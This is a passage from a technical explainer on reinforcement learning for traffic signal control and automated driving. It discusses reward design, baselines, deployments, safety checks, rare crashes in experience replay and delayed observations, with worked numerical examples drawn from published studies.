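| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 s | 8.2 s | 14.3 s |
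| Minus queue length | 6.6 s | 9.0 s | 16.2 s |
| Minus time lost | 6.8 s | 9.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Change in time lost | 8.3 s | 13.5 s | 22.5 s |
| Minus stopped time | 6.6 s | 11.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Vehicles through the junction | 28.0 s | 51.2 s | 55.7 s |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.3 s | 9.5 s | 21.3 s |
| Actuated control (no learning) | 8.7 s | 14.8 s | 27.9 s |

Rewarding the agent for reducing stopped time did not reduce it the most. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speed and queue length work better because they describe a single moment, whereas stopped time also depends on what happened earlier. Speed also reflects cars that crawl forward without stopping.

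The two rewards based on time lost, meaning delay relative to driving at the speed limit, should in theory lead to the same policy. If D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on are the time lost in successive intervals, the discounted sum of the changes is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is already in the past, so maximising this sum minimises discounted future time lost, just as maximising the plain reward does. The gap in the table must therefore come from how well the agent learns with each reward. Genders and Razavi also used a change in delay as the reward.

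*Pressure* brings in the road beyond the junction. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace the idea to a 1992 method for multihop radio networks, where each node compares its own backlog with its neighbour's. For a traffic phase,

pressure = sum over its movements of [saturation flow × (queue upstream − average queue downstream)]

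The saturation flow is the rate at which cars leave a queue during green. The average weights each downstream queue by the share of cars that will join it. Suppose 12 northbound cars are waiting to enter a road where 10 are queuing, and 6 eastbound cars are waiting to enter an empty road. With equal saturation flows, the eastbound phase has three times the pressure, 6 against 2, although its queue is half as long. An agent trained with a pressure reward learns to keep these differences small, but it needs detectors on the roads leading out as well as in.

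### Two cars on a side street

Throughput, the number of vehicles that cross, was by far the worst reward in Manchester. An example with invented numbers shows one way it can fail. A main road carries one car every two seconds, and when a queue has formed, one car a second can leave it. Two cars wait on a side street, and no others are coming. Serving them takes 16 seconds: five for yellow and all-red, six of green, and five to change back. Meanwhile, eight cars queue on the main road, and the queue takes another 16 seconds to clear because new cars keep joining it.

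| Period | Cars that cross if the main road keeps green | Cars that cross if the side street gets a turn |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 seconds | 8 | 2 |
| Next 16 seconds | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

Serving the side street gets two more cars through in total, but with a discount factor of 0.95 for every two seconds, a car that crosses 16 seconds later counts as only 0.66 of a car. The discounted totals are 13.3 for holding the main road's green and 12.6 for serving the side street, so the agent holds. If the agent observes only the number of cars in each lane and the current phase, it sees the same state 16 seconds or ten minutes later and makes the same choice. The two cars wait as long as the main road keeps flowing, and the agent gets the highest score it can. When rush-hour traffic fills the main road to capacity, no discount factor helps, because serving two cars means giving up 16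 that the main road can never make up.

A reward equal to minus the queue length does better if the agent looks far enough ahead. The agent loses 2 points for every second the two cars wait. Serving them loses about 144 points in total, mostly because of the temporary queue on the main road, so making them wait carries the larger penalty after 72 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.95, however, the penalty is about 78 for making them wait and about 100 for serving them, so the agent keeps them waiting. With 0.99, it serves them. A designer therefore has to check the reward and the discount factor together.

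Max-pressure control can fail in the same way. If it counts all the cars on each approach, ten moving cars on the main road always outweigh two stopped cars on the side street. If it counts only stopped cars, the side street gets the green at once. Max-pressure is mathematically proven to keep average queues bounded whenever some signal plan could do so, but this guarantee doesn't prevent two cars from waiting indefinitely.

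### Emissions and misleading averages

Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, tried to reduce emissions without including them in the reward. Their DQN's reward is the average of each vehicle's mass times its speed, so stopping a lorry lowers the reward more than stopping a car. They first gave all vehicles the same mass, which makes the reward equal to average speed. The results are averages over three training seeds at a simulated two-phase junction.

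| Controller | Waiting time | Vehicles through | Travel time | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, minus waiting time | 320 s | 381 | 22.6 s | 28.4 kg |
| DQN, minus queue length | 9 s | 654 | 49.5 s | 16.8 kg |
| DQN, change in waiting time | 4 s | 656 | 47.8 s | 16.2 kg |
| DQN, average speed | 17 s | 664 | 41.9 s | 14.3 kg |
| Max-pressure | 324 s | 348 | 26.5 s | 22.4 kg |

The speed reward led to the lowest emissions, though its lead over the reward based on change in waiting time was about as large as the variation between seeds. With mixed vehicle types, the two were nearly equal, at 12.5 and 12.8 kilograms. Lowering emissions can also conflict with fairness. In the side-street example, stopping and restarting eight cars burns extra fuel while two waiting cars only idle, so a reward based on CO₂ alone could keep the cars on the side street waiting longer.

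Rewarding the agent with negative waiting time or with the change in waiting time should also favour the same policy, by the same algebra as in Manchester. Here, negative waiting time failed badly and the change in waiting time gave the shortest waits, whereas in Manchester negative stopped time did better than the change in stopped time. The ranking of rewards therefore seems to depend on the junction and the training as well as on the reward.

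The DQN with the longest waits also had the shortest travel time, probably because average travel time included only vehicles that completed their trip, and the stuck ones never did. Such an average would also leave out two cars stuck on a side street. SUMO can hide them as well, because by default it moves vehicles that have been stuck for too long further along their route. *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Urban Traffic Light Control* criticises Genders and Razavi for ignoring this effect.

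### Detecting and correcting a mismatch

Designers can detect such failures by measuring what the reward leaves out, such as the longest individual wait, the delay for each turning movement and the number of vehicles still in the network at the end. Measuring throughput alone would not have revealed the difference in Genders and Razavi's experiment, where both agents let about 2,450 vehicles through but one caused more than five times as much delay as the other. Genders and Razavi acknowledged that they had not considered whether their policy was fair.

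One correction is to penalize the square of each car's waiting time, so that long waits count disproportionately. The penalty is then 3,600 for one car that waits 60 seconds but only 60 for 60 cars that wait one second each. Squaring the total queue, which Cabrejas Egea and colleagues also tried, does not have this effect because it ignores how long each car has waited. The agent also needs the waiting times in its observation to distinguish a new arrival from a car that has waited for minutes. Prashanth and Bhatnagar's early design included each lane's time on red in both the observation and the penalty. Al Asif and colleagues describe a similar change to max-pressure, in which a phase's pressure rises with the time since its first waiting vehicle entered the network. A simpler option is to set a maximum green time outside the learned policy, such as the 50 seconds Mundane and colleagues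 used, provided that the limit forces the signal to serve every waiting lane.

A city may also have several goals but be unable to say exactly how it weighs them. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with DQN and PressLight, a controller whose reward is based on pressure. The agents trained on their usual rewards in one simulator. A second simulator then scored them on a hidden objective that gave extra weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. The agents received only a total score for each run.

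One correction, *reward inference*, estimates the hidden weights from trial runs. Suppose a run with a delay cost of 10 and a stopping cost of 4 scores −18, and another with costs of 6 and 8 scores −22. The only weights that fit both are 1 for delay and 2 for stops, and the designer can retrain the agent with those. Real scores are noisy, so the method needs more runs and a regression. Across ten road networks, it was the only one of three corrections that typically improved on leaving the agent unchanged. The other two, which searched through possible weightings without estimating the hidden one, ended up worse. The comparison favours reward inference somewhat, because only it could fall back on the original policy. It can also retrain the agent only on costs that the first simulator can calculate, which excluded CO₂ and near-collisions.

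### Why the baseline matters

Cabrejas-Egea, Zhang and Walton (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, compared two kinds of DQN with a fixed cycle, with their own version of Surtrac and with MOVA, a commercial British controller that extends greens according to detector data. At a simple simulated crossing with no turning traffic, the total delays over one hour were:

| Controller | Total delay | Delay per vehicle |
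|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 143,661 s | 68 s |
| Surtrac | 29,008 s | 14 s |
| Dueling DQN | 28,304 s | 13 s |
| MOVA | 27,188 s | 13 s |
| Dueling Double DQN | 21,287 s | 10 s |

The dueling DQN reduced delay by 80% compared with the fixed cycle but caused 4% more delay than MOVA, so a comparison with the fixed cycle alone would have made it look much more successful than it was.

The learned controllers did much better at a more complex junction with three lanes on each approach. Total delay was 260,258 seconds with MOVA, 135,221 with the dueling DQN and 155,563 with the version that added Double DQN. Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues tested only the best agent of each type, and the ranking of the two DQN versions reversed between the junctions, so the exact margins deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

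Actuated control is a relevant baseline because so many signals already use it. Kwesiga and colleagues compared their PPO agent with an optimised actuated controller, and the agent reduced average delay for every movement, by 11% to 32%. The test covered one hypothetical junction, and the size of the advantage depended on how closely the traffic resembled the training data.

Max-pressure is often harder to beat. *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (2020) notes that earlier learning methods had not surpassed it. In *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021), a learned controller matched actuated control on travel time in one network but did not beat max-pressure. In another setting, the learned controller beat both because their changing cycles left neighbouring junctions poorly coordinated, even though those methods had much shorter waiting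 times.

Wizwand's *Traffic Signal Control on Jinan D_JN(1)* (2026) collects published results for one set of traffic data from the Chinese city of Jinan. It lists average travel times of 346 seconds for fixed-time control and 301 seconds for MPLight, a DQN with a pressure-based reward. Max-pressure, the rule that inspired that reward, did better at 274 seconds, and CoordLight, a newer learned controller, achieved 199 seconds.

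Max-pressure can also be a weak baseline if it is badly set up. In Mundane and colleagues' test, it let through an average of 348 vehicles, with a standard deviation of 201 over only three seeds. Max-pressure is known for stability, so such erratic results suggest a problem with its settings or implementation. The DQN's large lead in that test is therefore poor evidence that learning beats max-pressure in general.

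### On the streets in 2026

Traffic signals controlled by reinforcement learning were slow to reach real roads. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control* that there had been hardly any successful deployments, and blamed idealised simulators and observations that real sensors cannot supply. The Manchester project was an early exception. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues state that their research has since been used to manage real traffic, with help from the local transport authority, but they give no results from that use.

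*Traffic-R1* reports a newer deployment, in which a language model trained with reinforcement learning, rather than a DQN, controls signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day. It has cut average queues by over 5%. Rule-based methods have also been tested on real streets. Al Asif and colleagues report that a version of max-pressure based on travel times cut travel times by 4% compared with an optimised fixed-time plan.

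Beijing has some of the largest recent programmes. The *Beijing Daily* reported that AI traffic lights went live at 19 intersections in Haidian district and that the congestion index fell by about 19% (*北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%*, 2026). In Chaoyang district, it reported AI control at 62 intersections and half as many stops at lights on Chaoyang Road (*“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半*, 2026). It also reported that a cloud-controlled system from the navigation company Amap had been introduced at nearly 100 intersections (*“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口*, 2026).

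| Programme | Junctions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian, June 2026 | 19 | Speeds up about 21% and a congestion index down about 19%, at 13 of the junctions |
| Chaoyang, August 2026 | 62 | Average delay down at least 15% at the main junctions |
| Amap, November 2026 | Nearly 100 | Average stopped time down 19.4% |

These figures come from the operators and companies involved, and none of the articles mentions deep Q-learning or any other form of reinforcement learning. In Haidian, a large model analyses camera data and produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and the system can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds. China TransInfo's system in Chaoyang consists of five programs that coordinate, diagnose, optimise, control and evaluate. The company calls them agents, but this does not imply that they learn from rewards. Amap estimates traffic from its users' phones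 and sends timing suggestions to the police, so it needs no new roadside equipment.

The Haidian article contrasts the system with signals that keep the same timings all day, and none of the three gives a comparison with actuated control or max-pressure. Some of the gains may not need AI, because they followed changes that a traffic engineer could make by hand. At one of Amap's junctions, stopped time fell by 23.3% after the existing green time was redistributed, and at another it fell by 28.9% after one approach was given a separate phase.

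The choice of measure also affects how large the gains look. On a round trip along Chaoyang Road outside rush hour, which passes 58 signals, stops fell by more than half, from 18 or 19 to 7 or 8. The same article reports that stops on main roads fell by 25.2% after the system began coordinating green lights along them. The *Beijing News* welcomed the Chaoyang programme's results in a commentary, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), but warned that the system relies heavily on sensors and network links, and called for plans that let people take over quickly when these fail.

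## Driving decisions inside the vehicle

DQN selects from a finite set of actions, which suits a traffic signal with a few phases but not a steering wheel and pedals whose positions vary continuously. Researchers therefore mostly used DQN for *tactical* driving decisions, such as whether to keep or change lanes, or whether to wait or go at a junction. An ordinary feedback controller then did the steering and braking.

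### Why DQN rarely steers

If a designer divided steering and acceleration into 20 levels each, a DQN would need 400 outputs, one for each combination. A third control with 20 levels would raise the number to 8,000. A network can have 400 outputs, but the agent has to try each combination in many situations to learn its value.

Twenty steering levels would also be too coarse. If the front wheels turn up to 30° each way, neighbouring levels are about 3° apart. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), moving one level would change the sideways acceleration by about 17 m/s², nearly twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. With 100 levels the change would be about 3.4 m/s², which passengers would still feel as a lurch. If the acceleration command also had 100 levels, there would be 10,000 combinations of the two.

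A feedback controller avoids this problem because its output is continuous. It repeatedly measures how far the car is from where it should be and corrects more when the error is larger. Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev (2019), working at Ford, used one to steer a simulated car in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It calculates the steering from the road's curvature, the car's speed, heading and sideways offset, and the time allowed for a lane change. When the agent decides to change lanes, the program sets the target one lane width to the side and the controller steers towards it. The researchers separated deciding from steering because learning both at once could take a lot of training data.

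### A highway agent with a safety check

The Ford agent uses Double DQN, the variant that reduces overestimation of values. It drives on a simulated three-lane loop with up to 30 other cars and makes one decision a second. Its 27 inputs include four for each of six cars, the nearest ahead and the nearest behind in each lane. These four are the car's distance and relative speed, each measured both along the road and across it. The other three inputs are the agent's own speed, sideways position and sideways speed.

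The agent can hold its speed, accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or brake hard at 4 m/s². It combines one of these with keeping its lane, moving left or moving right, which makes 12 possible actions. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units and about 13,900 weights, less than a hundredth of the Atari network's total.

The reward has three equally weighted terms, for speed, lane position and distance to the car ahead. Each is 0 at best and close to −1 at worst. The speed term is

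exp(−(speed − desired speed)² / 10) − 1

With a desired speed of 30 m/s, the speed term is 0 at 30 m/s, −0.59 at 27 m/s and almost exactly −1 at 20 m/s. Below that it barely changes, so an agent in slow traffic would gain almost no reward by going slightly faster. The designers avoid this by adjusting the desired speed to the traffic. The distance term applies only when the car ahead is closer than a safe distance. If that distance is 40 metres, the term is −0.22 at 30 metres and −0.63 at 20 metres.

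Before the car carries out an action, a short-horizon safety check tests whether

gap − 3 seconds × closing speed > 15 metres

Suppose the agent is 40 metres behind a car and closing at 10 m/s. The left side is 10 metres, so the test fails, and the program overrides the agent's speed choice based on the time left before a collision. It brakes hard at two seconds or less, brakes normally between two and three seconds, and otherwise holds speed. With four seconds left, the car holds its speed even if the agent chose to accelerate. For a lane change, the program applies the same test to the car ahead and the nearest cars in the target lane, and it aborts the change if the test fails partway through. It also blocks lane changes that would leave the road.

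The check cannot prevent every crash. If a car were travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary queue, the check would first make it brake 90 metres from the queue, but it would need 112 metres to stop, even braking hard. The agent would have to slow the car earlier, before the check intervened.

During training, the check lets the agent learn from unsafe choices without carrying them out. The agent starts by choosing actions entirely at random, and in an outer lane a third of the 12 actions would take it off the road. Without a check, it would have to crash repeatedly to learn this, and each crash would end the episode. With the check, the program stores the unsafe choice and a collision penalty in a separate *collision buffer*, then carries out a safe action so the drive can continue. Each minibatch includes transitions from both this buffer and the ordinary replay memory. For those from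 the collision buffer, the target is just the penalty, with no future reward added, as when a game ends.

In repeated training, agents without the check never learned a decent policy and always ended up crashing. With the check, training settled after about 2,000 episodes, and the average reward was about −0.025 per decision, close to the maximum of 0. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra training examples from that of the replaced actions.

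Nageshrao and colleagues also compared the agent with rule-based driving, with and without lane changes. The agent had a higher average speed in light and medium traffic. In dense traffic, all three had similar average speeds because changing lanes was no longer safe or useful. The researchers did not report a collision rate for the trained agent.

The trained network still made unsafe choices, so the check stayed on after training. The researchers kept retraining the network on these choices for 30,000 more episodes, and it triggered the check less often but never stopped triggering it. They suggest that errors in the network's estimates and the rigidity of the rules may both be responsible.

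### Crossing a junction with a blocked view

At a junction without signals, a driver whose view is blocked has to edge forward to see whether the road is clear. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a DQN could learn to do this. The agent observes a top-down grid of the road that shows the position, heading and speed of each visible car and marks every cell hidden from view. It follows a fixed path and chooses only how to move along it. The reward is +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step.

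The researchers compared three sets of actions. In the simplest, the agent waits or goes, and once it goes it cannot stop. The second adds creeping forward. In the third, the agent accelerates, brakes or holds its speed all the way across. The baseline was a time-to-collision rule, under which the car waits until no other car would arrive too soon, assuming the others keep a constant speed. The researchers set the rule's safety margin to the lowest value that produced no collisions.

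With a clear view, the wait-or-go agent crossed 28% faster on average than the rule. In four ordinary scenarios, it had seven collisions in 40,000 trials. At a busy six-lane road, it crossed within the 20-second limit in 98.5% of trials, compared with 39.2% for the rule, but it collided in 0.84%. The speed-control agent did less well in most scenarios despite four times as much training and an extra input giving each car's time to collision, which supports giving DQN simple choices.

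The harder test was a left turn across two lanes, with objects 30 to 90 metres long blocking the view.

| Controller | Success, 30 m | Collisions, 30 m | Average time, 30 m | Success, 90 m | Collisions, 90 m | Average time, 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with creeping | 84.1% | 0% | 28.6 s | 87.6% | 0% | 28.7 s |
| DQN: wait or go | 70.7% | 29.2% | 12.0 s | 26.3% | 27.9% | 30.8 s |
| DQN: wait, creep or go | 92.8% | 7.1% | 11.7 s | 96.3% | 3.7% | 16.0 s |
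| DQN: speed control | 92.6% | 7.3% | 9.6 s | 86.2% | 13.8% | 10.3 s |

Creeping made a large difference, and the agent learned without instructions when to use it. The rule never crashed and failed only by running out of time. These collision rates do not predict what would happen on a street, because the simulated cars never braked for the agent and traffic was twice as dense as in the earlier tests.

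The reward helps explain why the agent accepted so many collisions. Ignoring discounting, each second of waiting lowers the reward by 0.05, and a collision yields 11 less than a successful crossing. A 7.1% risk of collision therefore lowers the expected reward about as much as 16 seconds of waiting does. With the 30-metre objects, the creeping DQN was about 17 seconds faster than the rule, so it earned a higher expected reward even though the rule was safer. A larger collision penalty would give safety more weight, but Isele and colleagues note that it is hard to eliminate collisions by adjusting the reward alone.

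The policies were also specialised. In a separate test with a clear view, an agent trained on right turns succeeded in 99.0% of them but in only 70.1% of left turns across two lanes.

### Following the car ahead

Keeping a steady distance from the car ahead requires small, continuous changes in acceleration, so researchers usually choose an algorithm other than deep Q-learning. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles*, chose DDPG over DQN for this reason. DDPG's action network can output any acceleration in the permitted range, here −3 to 2 m/s². Training adjusts that network to raise the Q-value estimated by a second network, so the program does not have to compare every possible action.

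The agent drove the second car in a simulated line of ten. It observed the gap to the lead car and both cars' speeds and accelerations, with the lead car sending its own by radio. The lead car repeated speeds that drones had recorded on a congested German motorway. The reward favoured a safe gap and a reasonable speed and penalised the square of the acceleration, so hard braking drew an especially large penalty.

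Human drivers often brake harder than the car in front, so a small slowdown can grow into a stop-and-go wave. The agent trained by Jiang and colleagues learned to leave a gap averaging about 50 metres and use it to absorb changes in speed. Its speed varied 54% less than that of a simulated human driver in the same position, and the speeds of the cars behind it varied 8% to 28% less. Its average speed was about the same as the human driver's. The researchers did not compare it with a hand-written controller designed for the same purpose. A later test on Interstate 24 used 100 vehicles to try to smooth real traffic.

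Car-following also shows what a simplified vehicle model can leave out. Most studies of the time treated the car as a point that accelerates exactly as ordered. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DDPG agent on such a model and then tested it on a more realistic one. In that model, nothing happens for 0.2 seconds after an order, and the acceleration then approaches the ordered value gradually:

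change in acceleration per second = (ordered acceleration − current acceleration) / 0.5 seconds

A car commanded to accelerate at 2 m/s² reaches 1.26 m/s² after 0.7 seconds and 1.9 m/s² after 1.7 seconds. The Ford highway simulator also left out this delay and lag. If they were included, hard braking would reduce a car's speed by only 1.6 m/s in the first second, compared with 4 m/s in the point model.

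Lin and colleagues had their agent follow a car driving at a constant 30 m/s. In the simplified model, it performed almost as well as the best possible controller, which they calculated separately. The delay alone made its performance slightly worse, and the lag alone had a larger effect. With both, the gap kept swinging between 0.22 metres too short and 0.73 metres too long. The car was still far from a collision, but it kept speeding up and slowing down.

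The agent had observed only the error in the gap and how fast it was changing. Under the realistic model, this is not enough to predict what happens next, because the car may not yet have carried out earlier commands. The agent could therefore request more acceleration when its earlier commands would already produce enough. Lin and colleagues added the actual acceleration and the most recent commands to the observation and retrained the agent on the realistic model. Its performance was again close to the best possible, but it needed a larger network and 1.5 million training steps instead of one million. They acknowledge that a classical controller may be preferable for such a simple task, which they chose because they could calculate the best solution.

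### How seldom a rare crash appears in replay

Experience replay creates a particular problem for driving because the most important events are the rarest. If an agent crashes once in a million steps on average and its memory holds the latest million transitions, there is a 37% chance that the memory contains no crashes.

If only one of the million transitions in memory is a crash, a random minibatch of 32 includes it once in 31,250 times on average. With one update for every four decisions, as in the Atari work, this happens about once in 125,000 decisions. At the Ford agent's rate of one decision a second, that would be nearly 35 hours of driving. The crash would appear in about eight of 250,000 updates before newer data replaced it. The network would also learn less from eight updates on the same crash than from eight different crashes. Error clipping reduces the effect further, because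 a penalty of −10 then changes the network no more than an error of 1 does.

Prioritised replay draws transitions more often when the network's error on them is large. If a crash has 1,000 times the typical error, and transitions are drawn in proportion to their error, the crash appears in about one minibatch in 31. A separate collision buffer also makes crashes appear more often. In the Ford study, this buffer led to slightly better policies than prioritised replay, possibly because it clearly separates safe and unsafe transitions.

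Sampling crash examples more often can also make the agent too cautious. Suppose a lane change ends in a crash one time in 100, the penalty is −10 and all other outcomes are worth 0. Its true value is −0.1. If half the training examples of that lane change are crashes, the network learns a value of −5 and may avoid a useful manoeuvre. Giving crash examples a smaller weight in each update can correct this. Examples from the Ford safety check do not need this correction, because the rule always gives the same result in the same situation.

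Sampling methods cannot supply crashes that the agent has never experienced. One alternative is to train the agent to respond to danger before a collision occurs. *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared a risk-aware DQN with a collision-aware one at junctions with blocked views. Another alternative is to create dangerous situations in a simulator. In *TerraZero* (2026), Wu, Rangesh and colleagues note that recorded driving consists mostly of routine lane-keeping and stops. Their simulator adds jaywalkers, construction zones and crashed cars to real road maps, so the agent encounters these hazards far more often than it would on a real road.

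### Reinforcement learning in driving in 2025 and 2026

Recent driving research relies mostly on policy-gradient methods. TerraZero, from the company Applied Intuition, uses PPO and *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive many cars at once and learn from each other's behaviour. Ten times a second, the policy chooses a change in acceleration from a fixed list. DQN also chooses from a fixed list of actions, but a system that does so does not necessarily use DQN.

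TerraZero simulates 1.3 million decisions a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, it would take under 40 seconds to simulate as many decisions as the Atari agent made in training. On val14, a standard set of simulated city-driving tests, TerraZero scored 94.2 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system from Apple, and 92.3 for the best rule-based planner in the comparison. An ordinary feedback controller carried out all the planners' decisions. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes an open-source version of this self-play approach that matches the benchmark results of GIGAFLOW and TerraZero.

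Self-play can also produce bad driving habits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them in real traffic. The policies ignored stop signs, relied too much on other cars to make way and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines.

Training on more varied roads and adding a little human driving data can reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play policies trained on ten maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests against rule-based traffic. With 10,000 maps, the rate fell to 3.2%. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%.

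Other systems first learn by imitating human drivers and then improve through reinforcement learning. *DriveDPO* (2025) compares this trend to the training of language models with human feedback. *DriveFine* (2026) generates several possible paths and uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method, to favour those that score better than the rest. In *CLEAR* (2026), reinforcement learning adjusts the path and speed that a pretrained model proposes. A separate controller then turns the plan into steering and braking, much as in the Ford design.

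Training camera-based systems this way takes a lot of computation. *OPTED* (2026) attributes this to the large number of practice steps and the need to generate realistic sensor images at each one. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) avoids much of this computation by using PPO to train a teacher that receives information about the scene directly. A second model that uses only cameras then learns to copy the teacher.

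A driving model can improve more by learning from moments when a human took over from the car than through reward-based training. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) compared the two approaches in simulated tests. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of tests, the reward-trained version in 77.3%, and a version that copied the human takeovers directly in 75.3%. A method that first corrected flaws in the takeovers reached 81.6%.

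Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, trains its driving software in simulation using reinforcement learning, according to its article *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate program in the car checks each path the software proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this checking program also uses reinforcement learning techniques, and that such training works only if the simulated traffic reacts to the car. Neither article names the algorithms, so they don't show whether Waymo's service uses deep Q-learning.

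Nvidia optimised its Alpamayo 2 Super driving model with reinforcement learning and opened it to commercial use in August 2026, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面 (*英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, 2026). The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 robotaxis in Europe. The service is not yet running, and Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the project will begin with data collection in Madrid in 2027.

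## Late, missing and false observations

Driving agents usually train in simulators that pause while they choose an action. On a road, traffic keeps moving while a camera or radar takes a measurement, a program turns it into a list of nearby cars, the network computes its Q-values, and the brakes or motor respond. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, so the action takes effect in a situation the agent has not yet observed.

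Even a 100-millisecond delay can change a decision. The safety check on the Ford highway agent requires the gap, minus the distance closed in three seconds, to be more than 15 metres. With a measured gap of 45.5 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the result is 15.5 metres and the check passes. If the measurement is 100 milliseconds old, the real gap is 44.5 metres, the result is 14.5 metres, and the check should have failed.

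Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who put learned speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville, point out that a simulator supplies exact traffic data immediately, while real roadside data arrive late and contain errors. Their controllers received speeds averaged over a time window.

### What a delay hides

The effect of a delay depends on how many decisions it spans. A delay of 100 milliseconds matters little to a traffic signal that decides every few seconds, but a radio link that chooses a channel every millisecond would be acting on observations 100 steps old.

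Suppose a car-following agent chooses an action ten times a second and its observations are 300 milliseconds, or three steps, old. It observes a gap of 40 metres. If it has braked at 4 m/s² since that measurement, the car is now 1.8 m/s slower than if it had accelerated at 2 m/s², so the best next action may differ even though the observation is the same. Q-learning assumes that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, but a late observation and the next action alone are not enough to determine them.

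Remembering recent actions solves the problem in principle. With a constant delay of d steps, the agent can use

x(t) = [s(t − d), a(t − d), …, a(t − 1)]

as its state, where s(t − d) is the newest state it has received and the rest are the d actions taken since. If s is the full state, older history adds nothing useful, so x(t) is again a Markov state. The same method works when observations are immediate but actions take effect late, because in both cases the agent has to choose an action for a state d steps after the one it observed.

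The number of possible states grows exponentially with the delay. Five actions and a delay of three steps give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 action histories, so a Q-table needs 125 rows for every row it had before. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021) proved in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* that this growth also makes the worst-case running time of policy iteration, a classical planning method, exponential in the delay. A neural network can receive the three actions as 15 extra inputs, but it still has to learn what the combinations mean, which can require a larger network and more training, as with the car-following agent of Lin and colleagues.

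Remembering actions cannot recover everything, because random events also occur during the delay. Derman and colleagues give an example with two states. The system switches state with probability p at each step, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state in which it takes effect. The best fixed policy earns a share of the maximum reward equal to

[1 + (2p − 1)ᵈ] / 2

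| Chance of switching | Delay of 1 step | 5 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

If the system always switches, the agent can count the steps and loses nothing. If it switches 90% of the time, a delay of 25 steps leaves the agent no better off than guessing. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. Adding a delay greatly reduced performance, but lengthening it did little further harm unless the researchers added random noise to the actions. On a road, a given delay should therefore matter less behind a car moving at a steady speed than behind one in stop-and-go traffic.

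### Training with the delay included

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied the shortest case, in which the agent has exactly one step to choose its action while the environment keeps changing. They showed that this is equivalent to a constant delay of one step. Their baseline was Soft Actor-Critic, which estimates Q-values and learns from replay, as DQN does, but also trains a separate policy. It performed worse with the delay than without it, even though it received the previous action as an input.

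A one-step delay slows the learning of Q-values. An action chosen now affects neither the current reward nor the next state, because the previous action is still being carried out. Its effect appears one step later, so the Q-value estimate needs two updates instead of one to reflect it. Ramstedt and Pal designed a new algorithm, Real-Time Actor-Critic, with this one-step shift built in, so it does not have to learn the shift from data. It learned faster and earned more reward than Soft Actor-Critic under the same delay.

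The researchers also tested both algorithms on simulated driving, where the agent had to stay on the road and avoid pedestrians. The new algorithm did better with the delay than Soft Actor-Critic did without it. Part of this gain may come from another change, which combined the policy and the value estimate in one network.

Derman and colleagues tested longer delays on Double DQN. One agent ignored the delay, and another received its recent actions as extra inputs. A third agent, Delayed-Q, used a *forward model*, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. With a delay of five steps, Delayed-Q ran the model five times, once for each pending action, and chose an action for the predicted state. During training, it stored each action with the state in which that action took effect, so the Q-network could learn as if there were no delay.

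The table gives average scores over five training runs. In cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can score at most 500. The noisy version randomly changes the masses of the cart and pole at every step.

| Task | Delay in steps | Delay ignored | Recent actions added | Current state predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 27 | 453 | 489 |
| Cart-pole | 25 | 41 | 41 | 324 |
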